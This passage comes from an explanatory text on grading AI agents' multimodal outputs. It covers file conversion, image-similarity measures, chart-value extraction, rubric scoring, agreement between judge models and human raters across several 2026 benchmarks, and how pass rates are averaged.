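| Rendering pages as pictures | Appearance | Formulas, speaker notes, hidden slides and columns that don't fit on the page |
| Transcribing speech | Words | Tone, pauses, music and noise |
| Sampling video frames | Still pictures | Sound, and anything that happens between two frames |

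Text extraction can miss text as well as pictures. A common Python library for Word files omits text in tables, headers, footers and text boxes from its list of a document's paragraphs. A grader that searches only this list would fail an agent that put the right answer in a table. A scanned page has no text to extract, so the grader has to treat it as a picture.

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a hospital system that uses a model to read scans and faxes and instructs it not to replace unclear numbers or dates with plausible ones. A judge needs the same instruction, especially if its prompt includes the correct value, because it could then read an illegible figure as that value.

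A spreadsheet cell can hold both a formula and the result from the last time a program calculated it. When an agent creates a workbook with a script, the file may contain the formulas but no results. A grader that reads only the results then finds an empty cell where a total should be, and the cell may also be blank in a rendered page. In MKA, the judge has to read the formula or calculate the value itself before declaring it missing.

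The opposite problem is a result without a formula. If the shop owner wanted a sheet that adds up the three products' sales, an agent could type 34 in the total cell instead of a formula. In a screenshot, the typed number looks the same as a formula's result, but it won't change when the owner corrects a sales figure.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) catches such faults by inspecting the original Office file instead of a picture of it. Its scripts check the internal structure, such as whether formulas work, search for required text, and confirm that the parts the agent had no reason to edit are unchanged. They don't compare whole files, because many different files could meet the same request. To test the scripts, Jiang and colleagues made 180 damaging changes to 36 correct outputs, and the scripts detected 174.

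A judge that reads only a file's internals can miss visual problems. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) gives its judge the cells of a financial workbook as text, with a list of stored formatting settings, and the judge has to infer from these whether the totals stand out visually. The settings can show that a total is bold, but a judge that never sees the page could easily miss a chart covering it.

The safest approach is to keep several versions of the same file. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) represents each slide as text with speaker notes, as structural data such as the order of animations, and as an image. MKA's judge can run code and view images, so it chooses a method for each criterion. Its prompt recommends starting with rendered pages and exporting every spreadsheet to plain text as well, in case a wide table runs off the page. Interactive files remain difficult to grade, and some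 of this judge's errors came from reading a web page's code without running it.

A transcript is enough to check some requirements for a recording but not others. Suppose the owner asked for a cheerful 20-second announcement of the three best sellers. A script can search the transcript for their names, but the transcript doesn't show whether the voice was cheerful or whether music drowned it out. Speech recognition also favours likely words, so it may hide a bad mispronunciation of "Desk Lamp" by transcribing it correctly. Requirements about the sound itself need a judge that can listen to the recording.

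The main decision with video is how many frames to keep. Sampling a 24-frame-per-second video at 8 frames per second gives a fault that lasts one frame a one in three chance of appearing in the sample. At 2 frames per second, the chance is one in twelve.

*KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) grades generated videos at 8 frames per second to catch brief defects. Repeating the grading at 4 and 2 frames per second changed the scores only slightly. This suggests that lower frame rates are adequate for average quality scores, but it is weaker evidence for a requirement that a single flash can violate.

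A grader can also take more frames where faults are likely. *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation* (2026) estimates how pixels move between frames and samples densely around the moments when the motion is least stable. This should catch more flickering objects, but it could miss a misspelt caption in a calm scene. But the sampler in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026), which is designed to catch brief anomalies, did as well as evenly spaced frames on general questions about videos when both kept one frame every four seconds.

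AGIBenchmark's test with reference solutions and deliberately wrong ones can also reveal information lost in conversion, if those files go through the same conversions as an agent's files. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, runs a similar test on its graders.

### Similarity to a reference file

Once the file is in a usable form, the simplest comparison measures how closely it resembles a correct one. For pictures, a common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small windows at the same position in both images:

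SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which shows whether light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

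Suppose the reference chart for the shop task is 800 by 600 pixels, with bars 120 pixels wide and 30 pixels of height for each sale. The agent's chart is the same except that the Wall Clock bar is 60 pixels too short and the Tea Set bar is 60 pixels too tall. Only 14,400 of the 480,000 pixels differ, so 97% of the pixels match even though two of the three bars are wrong. SSIM would also be well above 0.9, because most windows are identical.

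Suppose another agent draws a correct chart with the products in alphabetical order: Desk Lamp 14, Tea Set 9, Wall Clock 11. Its bars have the same heights, from left to right, as the wrong chart's. But its labels are also in a different order from the reference, so it would score slightly lower than the wrong chart. A correct chart with horizontal bars would score even lower.

In *Charts Are Not Images*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal when they asked image models to edit charts. The table shows the results for edits requested over a short conversation. A judge model gave the instruction score, which rates from 1 to 5 how well the chart followed the request.

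| Model | SSIM | Embedding similarity | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 0.718 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.705 | 0.83 | 3.10 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.689 | 0.82 | 2.90 |
| GPT-Image | 0.673 | 0.85 | 4.59 |

Imagen 4 has the best SSIM and by far the worst instruction score, and GPT-Image has the reverse. The instruction scores come from a judge and aren't ground truth, but this gap is too large to dismiss easily. On another task, Imagen 4 had an SSIM of 0.85 but scored only 1.30 for following the instruction.

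The third column uses a different method. A neural network such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. As *ChartE³* (2026) sets out, the grader then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

CLIP similarity doesn't depend on exact pixel positions, so it tolerates differences in layout better than SSIM does. In the table, it ranks the four models in the same order as the judge. But it's insensitive to the details that matter most in a chart. CLIP can also compare a picture with a caption, and *SVG-Score* (2026) tested its sensitivity to details by changing the captions of drawings. Changing a count or a position in the caption hardly affected the score, and changing the colours had only a limited effect. Replacing the drawing with a few coloured circles lowered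 the score much more.

*DiagramEval* (2025) found that CLIP-based scores for diagrams can be too low or too high. One diagram lost points because its layout and icons differed from the reference, even though its flow of data was right. Another contained all the words in the caption and scored well despite having no clear flow.

A reference file records one person's choices along with the actual requirements, so an output can score high on similarity by copying the title and colours, or score low because its design is different but equally good. Similarity is a much more reasonable measure when the task is to reproduce something exactly. *EvoCowork* shows its visual judge the reference picture for exact-recreation tasks but not for open-ended ones.

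### Asking a vision model questions

When many outputs would be acceptable, the grader can ask about the properties they should all have. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that depend on images, was an early example. In one task, the agent sees a picture of a man and has to add something like what he is wearing to a wish list. The shop sells many suitable shirts, so the builders didn't try to list them all. The grader works in three steps:

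1. It opens the wish-list page after the agent has finished.
2. It finds the product photo on that page.
3. It asks a vision model, BLIP-2, "Is this a polo shirt? (yes/no)" and "Is this shirt green? (yes/no)".

The agent passes if the model's answers contain "yes" both times. For tasks that involve posting a particular picture, the same benchmark requires a minimum SSIM score, which is suitable because only one picture is correct.

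The result depends on which questions the builder asks. For the shop chart, a vision model could correctly answer "yes" to "Is this a bar chart?", "Does it show three products?" and "Is the Desk Lamp bar the tallest?", and the wrong chart would still pass. Asking "Is the Wall Clock bar taller than the Tea Set bar?" would expose the mistake without requiring the model to read exact values. Builders can find questions like this by listing plausible mistakes and checking that each would change at least one answer.

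### Recovering the data behind a chart

A chart's values are the part with a clear right answer, so a grader can extract them and ignore the design. The best way to do this depends on what the agent delivered:

- If the agent wrote plotting code, the grader can run it with modified plotting functions that record the values they draw.
- If the chart is an SVG file, which stores shapes as text, the grader can read the coordinates of each bar.
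- If there is only an ordinary picture, the grader has to measure it. In the shop chart, the Wall Clock bar is 270 pixels high and each sale takes up 30 pixels, so the bar shows 9 sales.

The grader then compares the values by name:

| Product | Value in the chart | Correct value | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk Lamp | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Wall Clock | 9 | 11 | No |
| Tea Set | 11 | 9 | No |

It's worth checking the delivered picture even when the log contains the `draw_chart` call, since the agent could have replaced or edited the file afterward.

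Other types of chart need other measurements. *ChartAnchor* (2025) uses a separate extraction program for each type. Nguyen and colleagues extract the tops of bars, the sizes of pie slices, the quartiles of box plots, and the borders and colour values of maps.

Exact comparison suits a chart with three bars but is too strict for one with 500 points, where one misplaced point would fail the whole chart. Nguyen and colleagues therefore scale each chart's coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along its axes, match its data series with those in the reference, and calculate a similarity score. Scaling makes charts with different units comparable, but it can hide errors. If every bar value and the axis range were ten times too large, the scaled values would be the same as in a correct chart, so the grader should also check the original numbers.

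Ignoring order can also hide errors. *From Charts to Code* (2025) compares lists of values by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of values the two lists share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Applied only to the heights of the shop's bars, this gives a perfect score of 3/3, even though 14, 9 and 11 are attached to the wrong products. The comparison has to keep each value with its label.

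### From files to a score in DuMateBench

Reports and presentations have qualities that no single measurement captures, so many graders use a rubric. The rubrics in MKA average about 71 criteria. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so the judge can grade the file without seeing the agent's source material or solving the task again.

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines file checks, conversion and rubrics in a four-stage grading pipeline. Its 200 tasks are based on real requests to a commercial agent platform, and the agents' outputs range from text and spreadsheets to images and video.

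**File checks.** Scripts run 1,257 checks, about six per task. Roughly 93% of them test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required text. P is the share of a task's checks that pass.

The pipeline gives the judge each file in a form that suits its type, such as extracted text, spreadsheet formulas, rendered pages or sampled video frames. It also has a judge for audio, but Niu and colleagues don't specify whether that judge receives the sound or a transcript. The difference would matter for any criterion about how a speaker sounds.

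A language model drafts the criteria for each rubric before any agent's work is graded, and people review them. The design allows three to sixteen criteria per rubric, but the rubrics have three to eleven. Each criterion has five levels, from 0 to 4, with a description of what earns each level. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, picks a level and cites evidence for it, or marks the criterion "cannot assess".

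**Combination.** For each file, the grader divides every level by 4 and takes a weighted average. J is the mean of these averages over the task's files, with a missing file counted as zero. The final score is:

F = 0.3P + 0.7J

Suppose the shop chart passes all its file checks, so P = 1. An invented rubric has four equally weighted criteria: chart type, readable labels, the month in the title, and correct values. The chart earns level 4 on the first three. On the last it earns level 1, which the rubric defines as "one value in three is right". J is 13/16, or 0.81, and the final score is 0.87.

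That is a high score for a chart that would mislead the shop's owner. The benchmark also counts a task as complete when all its file checks pass, so it would count this one as complete. A builder who cares about the numbers should give them more weight or check them with a script.

The "cannot assess" mark separates bad work from missing evidence. If the pipeline shrank the chart until its axis was unreadable, the judge couldn't tell whether the values were right. Without the mark, it would still have to choose a level, and it might choose 4 because the chart looked tidy. As You and colleagues point out, a judge that lacks evidence has to rely on its own assumptions. Nobody reading the stored score would know that the judge had guessed.

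DuMateBench counts a criterion with this mark as zero, so J for the shrunken chart would be 12/16, or 0.75. Leaving the criterion out would give 12/12, a perfect score for a chart whose values nobody had checked. Counting it as zero removes any advantage in delivering a file that the judge can't inspect. But if the values were correct and only the conversion was at fault, the agent would lose a quarter of J for an error it didn't make.

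It's worth storing the marks for files the judge can't assess separately from ordinary zeros and counting them by file type. If the judge can assess none of the agents' charts, the problem is probably in the conversion, and the builder can fix it and grade the stored files again. If only one agent's charts are affected, that agent may be producing unreadable files, in which case it deserves the zero.

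## How far automated graders of multimodal outputs agree with people

A judge model may be able to read a file and still grade it wrongly. Studies usually test for this by having people grade the same outputs and comparing the results. For images, audio and video, published correlations range from slightly negative to above 0.9, and much of that range comes from how each study made the comparison.

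### The Modality Maturity Index

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 893 requests that call for text, images, audio, video, documents or a mixture. In one request, a user learning to crochet needs a video of the finger movements, still images of the patterns and a recording of how to say "crochet".

Every kind of output has its own rubric, written by people. The crochet request has three criteria for the video, one for the images and one for the audio, which must pronounce the word "kroh-SHAY". The benchmark then calculates two scores:

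- The Modality Presence Score is the F1 between the modalities that the model returned and those that the request called for. It ignores the content, and extra text costs nothing.
- The MMI Value measures the content. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the benchmark averages the criteria within each modality and then averages the modalities. A missing modality counts as zero.

The shop task calls for text and an image, and the agent delivered both, so its presence score is 1. Its text answer is correct and scores 1. If the image rubric has one criterion for the chart type and one for each product's value, the chart meets two of four and scores 0.5, which makes the MMI Value 0.75. The Tea Tray doesn't affect either score because a change to a website isn't an output modality.

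Patel and colleagues first tested five models without any media tools. Presence scores ranged from 15.6 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4. They were low mostly because the models couldn't produce what the requests needed. None could generate audio or video, and only GPT-5.4 could generate images. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how an assistant with media tools would perform.

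They also left too few files to test the rubrics. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 could call tools that generate images, speech and video. Patel and colleagues compared a judge's assessments of 1,499 of the resulting outputs with people's.

### What 70.8% agreement is worth

Human graders marked each output "correct" or "incorrect". The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored one criterion at a time, and an output counted as correct only if it got full marks on every criterion for its modality. The judge and the human graders agreed on 70.8% of the outputs.

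Both of them passed between 50% and 60% of the outputs. If each had passed 55% at random, they would have agreed on "correct" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and on "incorrect" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, for a chance agreement of 0.505. Scott's pi is then:

(0.708 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.41

The judge's agreement with people was about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The chance agreement in the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

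| Output | Number | Agreement | Scott's pi | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Image | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video has the highest agreement but the second-lowest pi, while audio has the highest pi. Chance agreement of 63% on video means that about three quarters of the verdicts were the same, so the judge could often match people without being good at telling right videos from wrong ones.

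The overall pi is also higher than the pi for three of the four modalities, whose average, weighted by the number of outputs, is only 0.34. This can happen because the overall pi also counts the judge's agreement with people that one modality's outputs are better than another's. That agreement doesn't help tell good images from bad ones, so someone who grades only images should expect a pi closer to 0.28.

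The all-or-nothing rule for combining criteria explains little of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues tried other pass marks, and the best raised agreement only to 73.2%.

### Why the judge and the people disagreed

Patel and colleagues read a small sample of the disagreements in each direction. When the judge failed an output that a person had passed, it had sometimes made a plain mistake. In one case, it counted three paragraphs in a text that had two and a title. In a few other cases, correctness was partly a matter of taste. Most of the rest came from rubrics too narrow for an open request. If someone asks for a cheerful poster, a criterion that names particular colours will fail some good posters.

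When the judge passed an output that a person had failed, the cause was again sometimes a simple error that a script would have caught, such as accepting a 30-second recording as 20 seconds long. But in most of these cases, the task was to edit a picture or video, and the output didn't stay faithful to the original. One task in the benchmark is to remove the people from a beach photo, turn it into a painting and make the sky pink. A painting of a different empty beach under a pink sky could meet every criterion about people, style and sky.

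Patel and colleagues rule out missing context as the cause because the judge had the original files. Another possible cause is the rubric guidelines, which forbid any criterion that a grader can settle only by looking at the input and give "Preserves the perspective of the original" as an example of what not to write. The judge's prompt also restricts it to grading the criterion in front of it. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly would ignore an unfaithful edit unless a criterion covered it. For editing tasks, the rubric needs at least one criterion that compares the output with the source.

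Even a perfect judge would have disagreed with the annotators in some cases. The annotators never saw the rubric and could look at the whole response, while the judge was given one modality at a time. If a video and its separate soundtrack were each fine but didn't match, the annotators could mark one of them incorrect, but the judge could not detect the mismatch. The 70.8% figure therefore depends on the judge, the rubric and the difference in procedure.

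Two other things limit how far the figure generalizes. The judge is a Gemini model, and the tools used Google models to generate images, speech and video, so bias toward its own model family could have affected its verdicts. The models that used these tools had none for making documents, so the document rubrics were not tested.

The study also doesn't report how often two people would have agreed. *AVENUE* (2026), which grades edited videos with sound, does report human agreement. Its judge agreed with individual people on 67.0% of paired comparisons, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (71.1%). The gap was much larger by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which was 0.353 between the judge and people and 0.546 between people.

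### Two judges that agreed with each other but not with people

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks built from real requests that employees of an AI company made to an office agent. Scripts check that the right files exist and open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then serves as both a text judge, which grades plain text, and a visual judge, which grades screenshots of slides, web pages, PDFs, spreadsheets and images.

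People scored 48 of the outputs, half text and half visual. The last row of the table compares Sonnet 4.6 with a second judge, GPT-5.4, on 1,853 text outputs and 1,428 visual ones.

| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from people | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Average score from Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Average gap on a single output | 0.134 | 0.303 |
| Rank correlation, Sonnet 4.6 and people | 0.79 | −0.26 |
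| Rank correlation, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two graders put the outputs in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Sonnet 4.6 ranked text outputs much as people did, but its ranking of visual files was not useful. It also scored the visual files 0.174 lower than people did on average.

The judge's visual scores were on average 0.174 lower than people's, but the average size of the gap on a single output was 0.303. The two figures would be equal if the judge had been too strict by a constant amount, so it must have scored some outputs higher than people did and others far lower. Adding 0.174 to every visual score therefore wouldn't make the judge agree with people.

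Zhong and colleagues also report inflated scores on spreadsheets and presentations, meaning scores higher than those for text. These scores could still come from a judge that is too strict, since people in the audit also gave visual outputs higher scores than text. The spreadsheets and presentations may have been better than the text.

The two judges can make the same mistake, so their correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that the visual scores are accurate. They read the same screenshots and follow the same rubric, so a page that renders badly misleads both. If both reward a tidy chart and neither reads the bar heights, both will pass the shop agent's chart. The larger set also included work from very weak agents, which raises the correlation because any two judges can tell a finished report from a nearly empty one. That doesn't show that either judge can rank two finished reports.

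Close agreement with a bad judge is in fact a bad sign. If judge 1 has a correlation of a with people and b with judge 2, then judge 2's correlation with people can be at most:

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = −0.26 and b = 0.87, the limit is about 0.25. So if both figures held for the same outputs, GPT-5.4 couldn't have been a good visual judge either.

*OmniVChat* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations with sound and video. Pairs of judges, drawn from six models in the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3 families, agreed on 87.8% to 96.5% of criteria. The paper rightly presents this as a test of how much the choice of judge matters.

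The negative correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 24 outputs. If those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.2. That range includes weak positive correlations, so the result doesn't establish that the judge ranks visual work backwards. The interval for text is also wide, from roughly 0.55 to 0.9. But the two intervals don't overlap, so even this small audit is good evidence that the judge was much worse on visual files than on text.

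### Why MM-ReportBench found much higher correlations

Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, had models write business reports with charts from tables of data. Six professional analysts scored 100 of the reports, and the correlation between their overall scores and the automated ones was 0.91. It was also high for each quality separately:

| Quality | Correlation with analysts |
|---|---|
| Claims supported by the source tables | 0.94 |
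| Chart data matches the source tables | 0.91 |
| Technical correctness of charts | 0.90 |
| Structure of the report | 0.88 |
| How well charts communicate | 0.85 |
| Novel insights | 0.82 |
| Appearance of charts | 0.79 |

The paper's main text gives the range as 0.82 to 0.94, which leaves out the last row.

Part of the difference from Meta's study lies in the statistic. A correlation between scores and a chance-corrected agreement between verdicts are on different scales. Suppose both graders' scores follow a bell curve and each passes the better half of the outputs. A correlation of r between the scores then produces this rate of agreement on pass or fail:

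1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.91, the formula gives 86% agreement, which is a Scott's pi of 0.73. Conversely, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61. The fair comparison is therefore between correlations of roughly 0.9 and 0.6, or between Scott's pi values of 0.73 and 0.41. The gap is still large, but smaller than 0.91 and 0.41 suggest.

Averaging also helps. The overall score in MM-ReportBench combines eight qualities, and the judge grades each report three times, so errors on single points partly cancel out. In Meta's study, by contrast, one misjudged criterion could flip the verdict.

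The benchmark also includes source data for checking the outputs. To verify a number in the text, three models each write a database query, run it on the source table and compare the result with the claim. The claim passes if at least two of them confirm it to within 1%. For charts, the grader extracts the plotted values and compares them with the result of a query. The grader's scores correlate most strongly with human ratings on the two qualities that depend most on these checks, and least on the appearance of charts, which can't be checked against the data.

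But 0.79 for appearance is far above anything in EnterpriseClawBench's visual audit, so checkable data can't be the whole explanation. The analysts in MM-ReportBench used the same rubric as the judge and agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.83. That suggests the questions were narrow and well defined, and it means little disagreement with the judge could come from anything other than the judge's errors.

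Using separate judges for text and charts also improved agreement with the analysts. When Lin and Tang had a single GPT-4o prompt score everything, scores rose by 8 to 12 points and their correlation with the analysts fell from 0.89 to 0.72. They attribute this to good writing compensating for bad charts, and vice versa.

Automated graders match people even more easily on averages over many outputs, but those averages can hide more disagreement. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had Gemini 3 Pro and three people score three models' written answers about text, audio, images and video. The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the people did in every modality. But on a scale from 0 to 5, it scored the Gemini model above the human average in all four modalities, by 0.27 on average, and scored Phi-4 0.10 lower and Qwen-2.5 0.20 lower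 than people did.

The judge may favour its own family, or it may exaggerate differences, since the Gemini model also had the best human scores. A test in which the judge's own family came last would help distinguish these explanations.

### Teaching videos, where experts disagree too

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an automated judge on 12 teaching videos. Twelve experts and the judge scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, taking into account its intended student. The judge's scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.85 on average, while the median expert's scores differed by 0.87.

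That makes the judge about as accurate as a typical expert, but the experts agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.38. The judge's average error fell to 0.55 when it was measured against a reference that one researcher had finalized after reading the judge's comments, which shows how easily a judge's output can influence the standard used to test it. The figures below use that reference, so they may overstate the judge's accuracy.

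The judge's scores were too high, by an average of 0.67 points on the three visual qualities and 0.24 on the seven others. When a GPT model replaced Gemini as the judge, these averages fell to 0.06 and 0.02. The GPT judge still overrated the accuracy of the visual content by 0.66, but its lower scores on the other two visual qualities mostly offset this in the average.

These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 videos. Still, the judge here was too lenient, while EnterpriseClawBench's visual judge was too strict and the judge in Meta's study erred in both directions. No standard correction for visual outputs would suit all three.

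People can also be wrong. In a video on meiosis, the narrator said that DNA replicates during Prophase I, when it does so earlier, in Interphase. The judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to assess it. An audit that treated the experts' answers as ground truth would have counted the judge's correct finding as a mistake. For factual claims, a builder needs annotators who know the subject, or a source to check against.

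### An image grader that fell behind

A grader can pass its audit and still give misleading scores later, because the outputs it grades change. GenEval is a widely used 2023 benchmark of 553 prompts that test whether an image shows the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Its fixed grader uses an object detector to find the objects, the image-text model CLIP to identify their colours, and a formula to work out their positions from the boxes around them.

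When the benchmark came out, this grader agreed with people on 83% of images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the grader against over 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. The table shows six of those models.

| Image model | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
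| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's automated grader closely matched human judgments for the oldest models, but it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low and ranked it third, while people ranked it first. That error is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers often report on this benchmark. The grader's scores also suggested that the best models had plenty of room to improve on GenEval when they were actually close to the maximum score.

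Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift" and say it happens because newer images differ from those the detector and CLIP can handle. They may well be right, but the growing gap doesn't prove it, because wrongly failing correct images lowers better models' scores more, as with CORE-Bench's grader. A grader that passed 80% of correct images and 19% of incorrect ones for every model would have given Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 45% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image about 76%, almost exactly their published scores. The actual grader had some of its weaknesses from the start, such as failing a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap.

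Either way, the original audit no longer supports the scores. *EPIC* (2026) treats GenEval as a secondary result and had GPT-5.5 re-examine images that the old grader had failed. Some of them looked correct, but like CORE-Bench's first correction, this check couldn't reveal wrong passes because it covered only failures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) still reports GenEval scores for comparison with earlier work, but warns that they differ substantially from human preference.

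The replacement benchmark uses longer prompts and a grader called Soft-TIFA, which splits a prompt such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" into its parts, asks a vision model about each one and combines the answers. Given one correct and one incorrect image, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a method that asks a single question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues found that the single-question method agreed less with human judgement as newer image models appeared, while Soft-TIFA stayed close to it, though they don't promise that this will last.

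### What to test for each modality

Pooling agreement across modalities can hide that a judge works for text but fails for images, so each modality needs its own sample, sensitivity and specificity estimates, and planted faults. The errors in these studies suggest which faults to plant, in addition to the file checks a script can do.

| Output | Faults to plant |
|---|---|
| Text | A wrong figure, a missing item in a list |
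| Image | Two swapped bars, one object too many, an object the prompt ruled out, a change outside the part to be edited |
| Audio | A mispronounced name, a recording that stops early |
| Video | A step shown in the wrong order, a false statement in the narration, a scene that differs from the source |
| Document | A chart that contradicts the table beside it |

Counting and negation are on the list partly because *DynEval* (2026) found that an existing image grader performed poorly on both. Documents need extra care because Meta's study couldn't test them and EnterpriseClawBench's visual judge handled many of them badly.

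The human comparison is more useful if one group grades with the rubric and another without it. If the judge disagrees with the first group, it is misreading the outputs or the criteria. If the two groups disagree with each other, the rubric omits something people care about, and a better judge won't help. In Meta's study, this comparison would have separated the miscounted paragraphs from the unfaithful edits.

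Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a way to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace a person when no reference answer exists. It needs at least three human labels for each item, but the same people don't have to label everything:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
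3. Calculate the chance-corrected agreement within each version.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, it reduces agreement by less than a set margin.

The default margin is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If their agreement is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the judge may lower agreement by up to 0.04. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little consensus for the judge to preserve.

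Researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each used whichever of five prompting methods suited it best. The 47% figure may be optimistic for a builder who picks the prompt and tests the judge on the same items. Results depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success on someone else's images is weak evidence that it will succeed on a builder's own.

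About 100 items per modality were often sufficient, so five modalities would need 500 items and at least 1,500 human labels. That is a lot of work, but a much smaller audit can establish little, as EnterpriseClawBench's 24 visual outputs show. GenEval's history also suggests labelling a fresh batch whenever a much stronger model appears, even if the grader hasn't changed.

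## Turning verdicts into an accuracy rate

An accuracy rate is the number of passes divided by the number of episodes counted, so two teams with identical logs can publish very different rates if they count different episodes or average them differently. The same is true of average partial-credit scores.

The definition of a pass can matter just as much. MLE-bench has agents enter past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) applied two definitions to the same stored entries. The pass rate was 34.2% when a pass meant finishing above the median and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal.

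### Averaging over episodes, tasks or categories

Suppose the shop benchmark has three tasks, and the agent attempted one of them more often than the others.

| Task | Category | Episodes | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sellers | Reports | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Stock count | Reports | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Refund | Payments | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A builder could report any of three averages:

- Over episodes: 12/20 = 0.60
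- Over tasks: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.50
- Over categories: (0.75 + 0) / 2, or about 0.38

Averaging over episodes gives the best-sellers task half of the total weight only because the agent ran it more often. Averaging over tasks avoids this and is usually the better default. If every task has the same number of episodes, the two averages are equal.

Averaging over categories makes sense when each category matters equally, however many tasks it has. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions with digital collectibles, gives equal weight to three kinds of task, so an agent can't score well by handling only the most common kind. But each task in a small category can strongly affect the average. Only three of *NFTBench*'s tasks based on real code require the agent to ask a question, so each would change that group's rate by 33 percentage points. The benchmark therefore combines them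 with the synthetic tasks of the same kind.

Similar choices arise for rates within an episode. If an agent recovers from its only mistake in one task and from 2 of 10 in another, the average of the two recovery rates is 60%, but it recovered from 3 of 11 mistakes overall, or 27%. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports the overall rate, which is less sensitive to tasks with only one or two mistakes.

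### Crashes, timeouts and broken tasks

When an episode ends abnormally, the cause should determine whether it counts. If the agent was responsible, the episode is a failure. Two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran the same version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Masters and colleagues calculate that Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are left out. The larger figure seems fairer, since a user who gets no patch still has the bug.

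Running out of time is also a failure if the limit was reasonable. But some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, had time limits too short for valid solutions to finish. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page describes a revision that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Besides tight limits, the revision dealt with outside software that had changed and instructions that didn't match the tests. A benchmark builder can avoid tight limits by timing the reference solution and leaving plenty of room for slower ones.

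If the infrastructure failed, the episode gives no evidence about the agent, so the builder should rerun it or leave it out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs with signs of an infrastructure failure, such as exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or no tool calls. But an agent may make no tool calls because it gave up, and excluding a run on that sign alone would then hide a real failure.

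Evaluators should remove broken tasks from every agent's denominator, preferably before anyone sees which agents passed them. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives results for the other 26. Some answer keys were wrong or contradicted the airline's policy, and some tasks required flights on dates that had already passed.

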